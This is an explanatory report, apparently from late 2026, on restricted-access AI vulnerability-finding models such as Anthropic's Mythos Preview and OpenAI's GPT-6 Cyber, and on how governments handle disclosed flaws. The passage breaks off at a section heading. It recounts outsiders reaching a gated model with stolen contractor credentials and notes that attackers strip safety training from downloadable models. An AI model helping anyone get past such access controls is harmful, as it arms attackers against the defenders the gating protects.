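Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with about 50 partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among them. In June the company invited about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people.

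OpenAI had begun two months earlier with a pilot, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Trusted Access for Cyber is its system for approving users and is now part of Daybreak, a wider security program. The company later added more permissive models. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the United States and Britain so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

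| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | About 50 organizations from April 2026; about 150 more invited in June | OpenAI gave no total when it expanded the program in August |
| Type of user | Makers of widely used software, large banks, infrastructure suppliers | Security teams, individual researchers, security vendors |
| Admission | Anthropic chooses organizations by how much damage an attack on their code would do | Applicants prove who they are and that their work is authorized |
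| Permitted work | Finding and patching flaws, simulating attacks, detecting threats | Blue: code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches. Red: vulnerability research, exploit validation, security testing |

A developer that chooses partners by importance can overlook a small project that thousands of larger ones depend on. If it instead accepts anyone who can show a legitimate purpose, it reaches more defenders but also gives impostors more chances to get access.

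OpenAI tightened its access rule for GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5. It first gave the model to a small number of approved customers because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). An organization needs Daybreak Red access, a further approval, single sign-on and multi-factor login, according to *GPT-6-Cyber* (TrustList, 2026). OpenAI plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers.

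Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's reasons for caution. The company rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability as Critical under its safety framework, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla classified as high severity. The Linux result comes entirely from OpenAI, but Mozilla had its own reason to judge the Firefox flaws carefully because it had to fix them.

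According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. Staying in scope matters more as models get better at writing exploits, because a tester's permission to attack one machine doesn't cover the one next to it.

### Unauthorized access on launch day

Anthropic failed to keep unauthorized users out of the model on the first day of Glasswing. Bloomberg News reported on April 21 that a few people in a private Discord channel had gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers.

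This was a failure of access control. The people who got in had never applied, so stricter vetting of applicants wouldn't have stopped them. Every partner, contractor and login adds another way in, so a program with 200 organizations has more to guard than one with 50, and a program open to individuals has more still. Hardware keys and single sign-on address this risk directly.

A developer that notices an intruder using stolen access can close the account, which limits how long the intruder can use the model. But by then the intruder may already have learned about flaws that nobody has fixed.

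### From discovery to repair

After the model flags a possible flaw, several steps remain before anyone is safer. A person reproduces the flaw and checks that it is new, and someone writes a report. The software's maintainers then design and release a patch, which users have to install.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners searching their own software had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed.

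Anthropic also reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla could do this quickly because it controls the code and employs people to repair it. Anthropic listed the result with evidence from partners and outside testers and didn't say how many of the 271 flaws were serious. It would be a mistake to add them to the 10,000 or to treat them as the share of the 10,000 that someone fixed.

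The repair figures come from a separate effort in which Anthropic itself scans open-source projects. The company keeps a running count on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
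| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

These rows aren't successive stages of a single process. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside firm's review, so some may be false alarms. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports went through them. Some of the other confirmed findings were duplicates, but Anthropic says many real flaws were still waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them.

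### How many flaws had been fixed

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, made the most widely quoted estimate in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 (10.5%) had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 (0.8%) were marked "fixed". People often summarize this as 10% disclosed and under 1% repaired.

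The first problem with that summary is its denominator of 26,153 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Some candidates are false alarms and many are duplicates, so nobody could fix them all. The count also leaves out everything that Glasswing partners found in their own software, so Garrity's percentages don't apply to the 10,000 serious flaws.

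The number of repairs is uncertain too. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as its ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity found only 217 fixes in the November ledger, when the dashboard listed 629, nearly three times as many. Yet the two records almost match on how many findings Anthropic had reported to maintainers, with 5,087 on the dashboard and 5,083 implied by Garrity's figures. Perhaps Anthropic is slow to update the ledger, but its glossary doesn't explain the difference in fixes.

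According to the dashboard, maintainers had patched about 12% of the issues Anthropic had reported to them by November. This is a fairer measure of their progress than a percentage of all candidates. The figure is still low, but some reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks the count misses unannounced patches. The dashboard can't show how many users installed the patches.

Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws in the May figures had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has good reason to hide details of unpatched flaws, but less reason to leave a mismatch between two of its own totals unexplained, since explaining it wouldn't help an attacker.

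### Too few people to confirm and repair flaws

By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000 of them. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Six outside firms do most of the reviewing. They reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report.

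Maintainers are short of time as well. Many are volunteers, and they had already been receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch, and by May 22 maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers, they used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been easier, so the comparison isn't exact. Anthropic says the companies were faster because they could change their own code without writing to a volunteer and waiting for an answer.

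The queue creates its own risk, because other people can find a flaw while the report waits. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. An attacker who found a waiting flaw would have had no reason to report it. Garrity's earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, identified ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed within its own 90-day limit and 168 more that were approaching it.

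Flaws can also remain dangerous after they are disclosed. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* that by October 5, attackers were exploiting a critical flaw that Mythos had found in the file-sharing program Rejetto HFS. In November, Garrity thought attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws from Glasswing. That is reassuring, although some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

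### The disagreement over severity

With so few people available, someone has to decide which flaws to address first, and Claude's severity ratings are a poor guide. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Independent reviewers also found that Mythos Preview often overestimated severity, which matters because maintainers might play down flaws in their own software. By May, the reviewers had checked 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but judged that only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings.

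Part of the reason is that severity depends on how people use a program. A bug may be in code that no outsider can reach, or be usable only by an attacker who already controls the machine. Garrity suspects that Claude made a generic judgment without instructions from a specialist in rating flaws. If so, better instructions might reduce the gap.

Anthropic's 94.2% "true positive" rate includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers still spend time reading those reports, so the rate doesn't measure how useful the reports are to them.

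Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, confirmed a much lower share of reports. Of the first five findings Mythos reported in curl, one was a vulnerability. Poireault writes that by November 6, Stenberg had received 45 reports through Glasswing and analyzed 34. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. One project can't establish a general error rate, but curl shows that a maintainer may have to review many reports to find a few minor vulnerabilities.

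Overrating a flaw's severity causes trouble for users too. Many companies can take weeks or months to patch a flaw after its disclosure, according to *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), and Anthropic has urged them to go faster. But a patch can break working software, so users need to test it first. An organization that treats every AI finding as an emergency may skip those tests to fix bugs that could have waited.

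### Who was left out

Hours after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in financial executives to warn them about it. Several large American banks then began testing the model. European banks without access could not run the same checks, and the French developer Mistral AI started work on its own model in response. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, nevertheless praised Anthropic for limiting access.

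Anthropic's June expansion included organizations from more than 15 countries, but a temporary US ban on foreign users soon interrupted access to its newest models. This suggests that a foreign bank can't fully count on an American model when planning its defenses, even after gaining access.

The programmer and teacher Andrew O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford demanding compliance contracts, but that the open-source projects their products depend on can't afford them. The independent maintainers of those projects then receive the reports from other people's tools.

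One remedy is to reach small organizations through their suppliers. OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program lets approved security vendors use its models in the services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists Cloudflare and Cisco as examples. A dental office, for example, doesn't need its own access to GPT-6 Cyber if the company that runs its firewall has it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives individual security professionals a less restricted version of its public models.

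Anthropic launched OSS Scanner for open-source projects on October 8. Maintainers can enroll a project and receive free, regular scans by the company's strongest models. They get the model's reports without human review, so they don't have to wait for one of the outside firms. To qualify, a project must be established and important to many users' security, which is roughly what Google's older scanning service, OSS-Fuzz, requires.

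This suits some projects well, because a maintainer who knows the code can often dismiss a false alarm faster than an outsider could investigate it. Participation is also voluntary. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it doesn't help the overloaded volunteers O'Shei worries about, who need someone to write the patch. Anthropic does partner with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers process reports.

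Garrity thinks the work of checking reports is shifting to the people Glasswing promised to help. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. On November 2, it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of others. The duplicates give Garrity's view some support, because Anthropic could remove them itself before sending reports.

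### How widely to admit defenders

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without effective safeguards. Until then, it wanted a small program so that the makers of the most important software could search for flaws first, because one repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools eventually, but said it was holding back a general release because no developer had safeguards that were both strong and precise enough.

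In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from much the same forecast. Saxe says downloadable models are only a few months behind the restricted ones. Attackers can strip out their safety training, train them to hack, and use them unmonitored. They would be foolish to rely on a company's online service, where a dedicated team can spot and block them. Restricting that service therefore mostly keeps out defenders, who outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the systems under attack. Saxe would offer the strongest models widely, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse.

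Saxe also doubts that wider access would cause a crisis, because AI tools for deceiving people had been available for years without transforming crime, and skilled attackers could already break into almost any organization they chose. The evidence from deception tools is about phishing and may not apply to models that write hundreds of exploits. The existing abilities of skilled attackers offer limited reassurance, because the worry is mainly about unskilled attackers, who could not do this before.

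Both sides expect the restricted models' lead to last months rather than years. They disagree about whether giving access to a few dozen or a few hundred organizations during those months helps defense more than giving it to everyone. The repair figures partly support each side. If maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already get, letting thousands more people search the same open-source projects will mostly produce duplicates. But many of the weaknesses Saxe wants defenders to tackle are administration pages left open to the internet, missing multi-factor login, out-of-date software and similar problems. An organization can fix these itself without adding to maintainers' backlogs.

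This suggests granting access according to what applicants can repair. Companies that own their code and administrators who control their networks can fix the flaws they find, so there is a good case for admitting them quickly. Outsiders who want to search other people's software need a stronger justification, unless they also supply patches. Neither company has published figures showing how closely its selection follows this pattern.

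### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A developer could measure the length of the head start by running the best downloadable models every month on code containing flaws it has found but not yet revealed, without telling the models where to look. If those models found most of the flaws before users had installed the patches, restriction would have gained defenders little time. Research on Windows, described earlier, found a large gap between OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and downloadable models in 2026. The test in which small models recognized a Mythos flaw is weaker evidence of how long the head start lasts, because the tester showed them the faulty function.

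Because Glasswing's first partners joined in April and the next group could join from June, Anthropic could test whether access leads to repair by comparing how many serious flaws each group fixed per month before and after joining. The groups differ in other ways, but a large jump when each group joined would be hard to explain otherwise. If small organizations improved as much as large ones, that would be a strong argument for admitting more of them. If they found flaws but fixed few, they would need engineers more than access.

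Developers already have some of the evidence needed to test Saxe's claim that attackers avoid monitored models. They know how many accounts they have closed for hacking, how long the misuse lasted before they noticed, and whether the users had passed any vetting. Investigators of break-ins can sometimes tell which model the attacker used. If most attackers used downloadable models, developers could relax their vetting with little added risk. If attacks often came through approved or stolen accounts, even the current programs would be too loose.

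## Reporting a finding to a government that both defends and attacks

The main reason to tell a government about a finding early is that it can reach far more defenders than the few hundred a developer can brief itself. But the agency best placed to understand a new attack may also want to use it. In the United States that agency is the NSA, which protects the government's most sensitive systems and also breaks into other countries' systems.

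### The case for telling a government first

A broken cipher has no single maker to notify, so someone has to alert thousands of organizations. Most of them will take a notice from a national security agency more seriously than a blog post by an AI company.

Governments can also give orders. The NSA sets requirements for systems that hold classified information, and CISA can direct federal civilian agencies to fix a flaw by a set date. Neither power extends to most private companies, so a bank or hospital gets only advice unless its own regulator turns that advice into a rule.

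An intelligence agency may also know things that the developer can't find out, such as whether a foreign service already has the same method. That could change the decision, because keeping a method secret protects nobody from an attacker who is already using it. But officials may be unable to share what they know without revealing how they learned it, and may then ask the developer to keep quiet for reasons it can't examine.

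### The NSA's conflict of interest

Techdirt's *Security Researchers Find RSA Even More Completely Compromised By The NSA* (2014) recounts a December 2013 Reuters report that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a weakened encryption standard the default in its software. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, but that the agency was also the most useful source of technical information in the first days of December 2026.

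NSA officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness they believe only the United States can exploit, perhaps because the attack needs enormous computing power. The agency then has less reason to get the weakness fixed. An attack on a cipher could easily qualify. If it took 2⁸⁵ steps, a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 15 months for each key, which is beyond most criminals but probably within reach of a few states. But officials who label a weakness NOBUS are predicting what others can do, and OpenAI reportedly reached the same result as Anthropic within months.

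The NSA may have known about the weaknesses before the companies reported them. Soghoian calls who found them first a key question, and points out that only people with access to classified information can answer it. If the agency did know, it learned from the reports mainly that others could now find the weaknesses too.

### How the US equities review works

The US government manages this conflict of interest through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to disclose a flaw so that the product's maker can fix it, or keep it secret for intelligence, military or police use. Officials developed the process in 2008 and 2009, but the public learned of it only in 2016, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requested the documents.

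The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a charter released in November 2017, sets the current rules. It favors disclosing a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. A board of officials from ten departments and agencies settles disagreements. Its members include Defense, the CIA and Justice, which have uses for flaws, and Treasury, Energy and Commerce (which includes NIST), which have industries to protect.

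| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| An agency reports a flaw to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it | As soon as possible |
| The secretariat tells the other members | One business day |
| Members with an interest in the flaw agree or object | Five business days |
| Objectors try to reach agreement with the agency that reported it | Seven business days |
| The board decides, by a vote if necessary | Monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
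| If the board chose disclosure, the reporting agency normally tells the maker | Preferably seven business days |
| If the board chose secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw | After a year |

A disputed flaw could take about two months to be reported to the software's maker without anyone missing a deadline. That delay was modest when people took years to rediscover most flaws, but it is long for a flaw that AI tools can find, because Linux maintainers often hear of such a bug from several people on the same day.

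Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, said in a statement reproduced by Sauter (2017), in *Document*, that the board weighs four groups of interests: defense, intelligence and police work, commerce, and relations with international partners. For a particular flaw, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much they depend on it and how severe the damage could be.

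The NSA runs the board's secretariat, submits many of the flaws the board reviews, and is one of the main users of those the board withholds. It also takes over any flaw another agency finds in equipment the NSA has certified, according to TechTarget. Supporters of this arrangement could reasonably argue that no other agency understands flaws as well. But the smaller members have to judge an NSA recommendation largely on what the NSA tells them.

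### Exceptions and published figures

If a company sells a government agency information about a flaw under a nondisclosure agreement, the agency may be unable to tell the maker of the affected product. TechTarget quotes Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked many of its secrets, calling this a potentially "enormous loophole" for people who sell exploits. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* reports similar criticism.

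The charter also excludes some kinds of flaws from review. Mozilla welcomed signs that the White House coordinator could veto these exceptions, but noted that the process for granting them is classified.

A 2019 law requires the director of national intelligence to tell Congress's intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded. Since a 2022 amendment, the director must also publish how many flaws were disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have patched. The law is printed in the U.S. Code's *Report on national security systems* and the sections that follow it.

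The first published figures cover fiscal year 2023, when agencies disclosed 39 flaws, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, adds that the board had first considered ten of these in earlier years. The number patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it.

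The ten reconsidered flaws suggest that withholding isn't always permanent, which is encouraging. But the number submitted remains classified, so outsiders can't tell what share of the flaws it found the government disclosed. In 2015, the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

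The review also has a weak legal basis. When the charter came out, the policy analyst Andi Wilson said in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that "this is policy not law" and that any administration could change it at will. The reporting law requires officials to count decisions but still leaves the rules for making them to the White House.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

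EternalBlue is the standard example of the risk when an agency keeps a software flaw secret. It was an NSA exploit for Windows that let an attacker take over a computer through its file-sharing service without any action by the user. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it.

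Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for it in April, and in May the WannaCry malware used that exploit to spread from one unpatched computer to the next. The Washington Times (2017) reports that the attack reached more than 150 countries and hit Britain's National Health Service.

This flaw got out through theft, but arguments about withholding flaws usually focus on the risk that someone else will rediscover them. RAND's figure of 5.7% a year would have put the chance of rediscovery over five years at about one in four, which the NSA might have considered acceptable for a valuable source of intelligence. That figure doesn't include the risk of theft. Theft also does more damage than rediscovery, because the thief gets a tested exploit and can release it to everyone at once.

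The failure was also invisible to outsiders until the leak. Microsoft's customers could not have known in 2014 that their own or an allied government knew of a flaw in the software they were running. An AI developer that reported a flaw and heard nothing more would also be unable to detect a similar failure.

Earlier disclosure by the NSA would have given users years to install the patch before WannaCry. But the attack doesn't prove that the agency should have disclosed the flaw on the day it found it. The agency may have prevented attacks or caught spies with the flaw, and the victims had had two months to install the patch.

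### The agencies' defense of keeping some flaws

In the 2017 statement, Joyce argued that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Criminals and hostile states would keep using the flaws they had, while the United States would lose its means of watching them. Exploits also help investigators trace attacks and collect evidence of crimes. Joyce knew of no country that disclosed everything it found, and thought the many countries that put espionage first were also wrong.

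Joyce also argued that American disclosures would rarely close the holes that adversaries were using, because the government can't see what adversaries have found. This part of his defense matters most to AI developers. The argument was plausible in 2017, when RAND's data suggested that two groups seldom knew of the same flaw. If attackers and the NSA now search with similar models, they are more likely to find the same flaws, and each disclosure is more likely to close a hole that an adversary has found.

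Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the US must change how it decides whether to disclose software flaws or keep them for offensive operations, because AI will uncover so many more. Recent figures support their argument. The government's review disclosed 39 flaws in a year, while Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 findings in open-source software by November 2026. A board that meets monthly can't debate flaws individually at that rate. It could disclose most kinds automatically and discuss only the exceptions, or it could let agencies keep flaws by default while they await review. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which approach the board had taken.

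### Whether the review covers a broken cipher

The equities review may not apply to the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, because officials designed the review for flaws in products.

A cipher weakness probably counts as a vulnerability. The reporting law defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in "an information system or its components", and an encryption method is a component of nearly every such system. The charter is similarly broad and covers weaknesses in "information systems and technologies".

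A flaw that a company reports to the government may not qualify for the review. According to CERT/CC, a vulnerability must be both newly discovered and not publicly known, and it is newly discovered "when the USG [US government] discovers" it. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) likewise describes the process as covering flaws that the NSA and other agencies discover. But the charter's statement of purpose refers to the government obtaining knowledge of a flaw, which would include being told about it.

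The review also assumes a maker who can write a patch. For a cipher, the nearest equivalent is probably NIST, which can change the standards but can't update anyone's systems.

The charter allows options between full disclosure and secrecy. Agencies can issue advice on protection without revealing the flaw, or inform allied governments at a classified level. The NSA did something very similar in December, when it told operators to change their encryption and briefed Britain privately. But the public accounts of the agencies' statements don't establish whether the board met or whether anyone put the findings through the review.

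The warning does not prove that the NSA had given up all use of the weakness. An agency could urge its own country to replace a cipher while using the attack on foreign messages it had already recorded, or on governments slow to replace the cipher. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this. But a developer that wants to rule it out would need an agreement on how the agency may use the finding, and the charter's clause on private partners covers only disclosure.

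Developers can avoid leaving the whole decision to the board. For an ordinary software flaw, the simplest way is to tell the maker and the government at the same time, so that the patch doesn't depend on officials' approval. For a cipher, the developer could also give the method to independent cryptographers, as Anthropic did before publishing its lattice papers. Telling more people adds some risk of a leak, but if only the developer and the government know, the developer has little leverage when officials ask for another six months of secrecy.

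### Reporting duties in China and the European Union

American companies can generally choose whether to report a flaw in somebody else's product. China and the European Union require makers to report flaws in their own products, but under very different conditions.

China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect on September 1, 2021. A company that provides hardware or software in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering or learning of it. The report must include the affected versions, the flaw's technical characteristics and the likely harm. The duty applies even if nobody has used the flaw and no patch exists.

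The regulations encourage but don't require outside researchers to report flaws too. Researchers normally can't publish details before the maker has a fix, and they can't give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. In 2021, engineers at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, to its American maintainers. Chinese press reports said the ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

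Defenders worry that China's intelligence services see the reports before a patch is ready. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that information from the ministry's database reaches the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. China has published no equivalent of the American charter on how the government decides what to do with flaws. An American developer that privately warns a maker with a Chinese business should assume that the two-day period may have started. In 2025, Microsoft stopped giving exploit code in advance to security partners in countries with such reporting rules.

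The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports in fewer cases. Since September 11, 2026, makers of products with digital elements sold in the EU have had to report a flaw in their products once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. The act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw on a system without the owner's permission, so a successful test by a good-faith researcher doesn't count. Makers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an intruder tampering with its updates.

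The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. All three go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The response team normally passes them to its counterparts in other affected countries, but can delay doing so for security reasons.

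| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US equities review | Federal agencies | Discovering a flaw that is not public | As soon as possible | Other agencies, through the NSA's secretariat |
| China's 2021 regulations | Makers of network products | Discovering or learning of a flaw in their own product | Two days | The industry ministry |
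| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | Learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, or of a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours for the first warning | A national response team and ENISA |

The European trigger for reporting gives governments much less to hoard, because at least one attacker already has the flaw by the time a maker reports it. Even so, dozens of security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that a shared store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and that governments might use it for surveillance.

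Neither rule is well suited to a weakness in a cipher. An AI developer that finds one in a public standard doesn't make the products that use the standard. The European duty would apply to the makers of those products only if attackers had begun to exploit the weakness in them. It is less clear whether a company selling in China would have to report, because reading the news of the weakness could count as learning of a flaw in its own product.

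### What US agencies asked of AI developers in 2026

Reports of particular flaws matter less to an agency with access to the model that found them. In February 2026, the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to allow "all lawful purposes" as the terms of use for its models. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

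The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it used Mythos Preview during the dispute, two unnamed sources told Axios in the spring (*Scoop*). Later in the year, current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

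Flaws that the NSA finds this way clearly count as discovered by the government, so they fit the equities review better than flaws that Anthropic reports. But the public can't see whether the agency submits them to the review, and Anthropic can't either unless the NSA tells it.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Defense One reports that participation is voluntary and that the government gets access for up to 30 days before a developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and other offices. The order forbids a mandatory licensing system, and the White House later told developers that the program would not include models whose weights anyone can download.

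Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the government could use the 30 days to look for flaws in systems such as electricity grids and public hospitals. Michael thought the leading companies had all agreed, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). The government's search could help defenders who would never qualify for Project Glasswing. But the NSA could also spend the month searching foreign systems, and software makers outside government would start their own searches a month after the government.

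Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, went further in the second half of the year, saying at an industry event, "We want access to all the models." He didn't name the companies involved. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or using a model to test the security of classified networks. A company can monitor use of its own service and cut it off, but it has much less control over a copy on a classified network. In early December, Reuters reported that the NSA had also proposed a "first look" at the results of AI cryptography research.

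The White House Accord of September 29, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), is a separate agreement about how companies control their models. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed it with Trump. They promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

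The accord had no dates until the White House published some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

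These commitments don't require a company to tell the government about a flaw in another company's product or a weakness in a cipher. But the accord gives intelligence officials a regular role in companies' safety work, because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates. The director must also report the annual figures on the equities review to Congress.

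### What allies and foreign users lose

When the US government learns of a finding first, it decides when to tell other countries. Britain, the ally known to have heard early about the December weaknesses, learned of them when the NSA briefed the NCSC. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, so the briefing went to another government that both defends and attacks. GCHQ also has an equities process, which an independent commissioner has overseen since 2022.

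Most countries don't have Britain's relationship with the NSA. A German hospital or an Indian bank uses the same encryption as an American one but had to wait for the public notices, which didn't name an algorithm. It lost time it could have spent finding its exposed systems, and its government's mathematicians had no chance to judge how urgent the problem was.

The review gives less weight to the interests of foreign users. The charter's stated aims include protecting core internet infrastructure, which everyone shares, but also the American economy in particular. Other countries count mainly as what Joyce called "international partnership equities". A flaw is most valuable to an intelligence agency when foreign governments and companies use the affected product, so the people most exposed when the flaw is withheld may have the least say in that decision. Foreign users do benefit when the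 board chooses disclosure, because a patch normally goes to users everywhere.

Access to models also depends on the US government. Britain has access to Mythos through its AI Security Institute, according to Axios, but the temporary US ban on foreign users showed how easily an ally could lose it. Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during that dispute.

*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues for making disclosure a coordinated international effort that includes software makers and infrastructure operators as well as governments. The obvious objection is that the method could leak. If ten governments each demand it first, ten agencies have to guard it, and EternalBlue leaked from the NSA, one of the best-funded agencies of this kind. Some of those governments would also want to use the method themselves.

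A developer can reduce this problem by varying how much detail it gives each recipient. Defensive agencies in many countries could receive the name of the affected algorithm, the estimated resources an attack would require and a date for the public warning, while only the few people who need to check the method would receive it. This would give allies most of what they need to plan a migration. A long delay would also be harder to hide, because officials in several countries would notice if the date passed without a warning.

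## Government limits on who may do the research

In the fall of 2026, US officials asked AI developers to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption, according to several news reports. By early December, the NSA was reportedly also considering rules on who could do such work. Nearly all the details come from unnamed sources, and the government had not published any rules by December 8.

### The rules the NSA was said to be weighing

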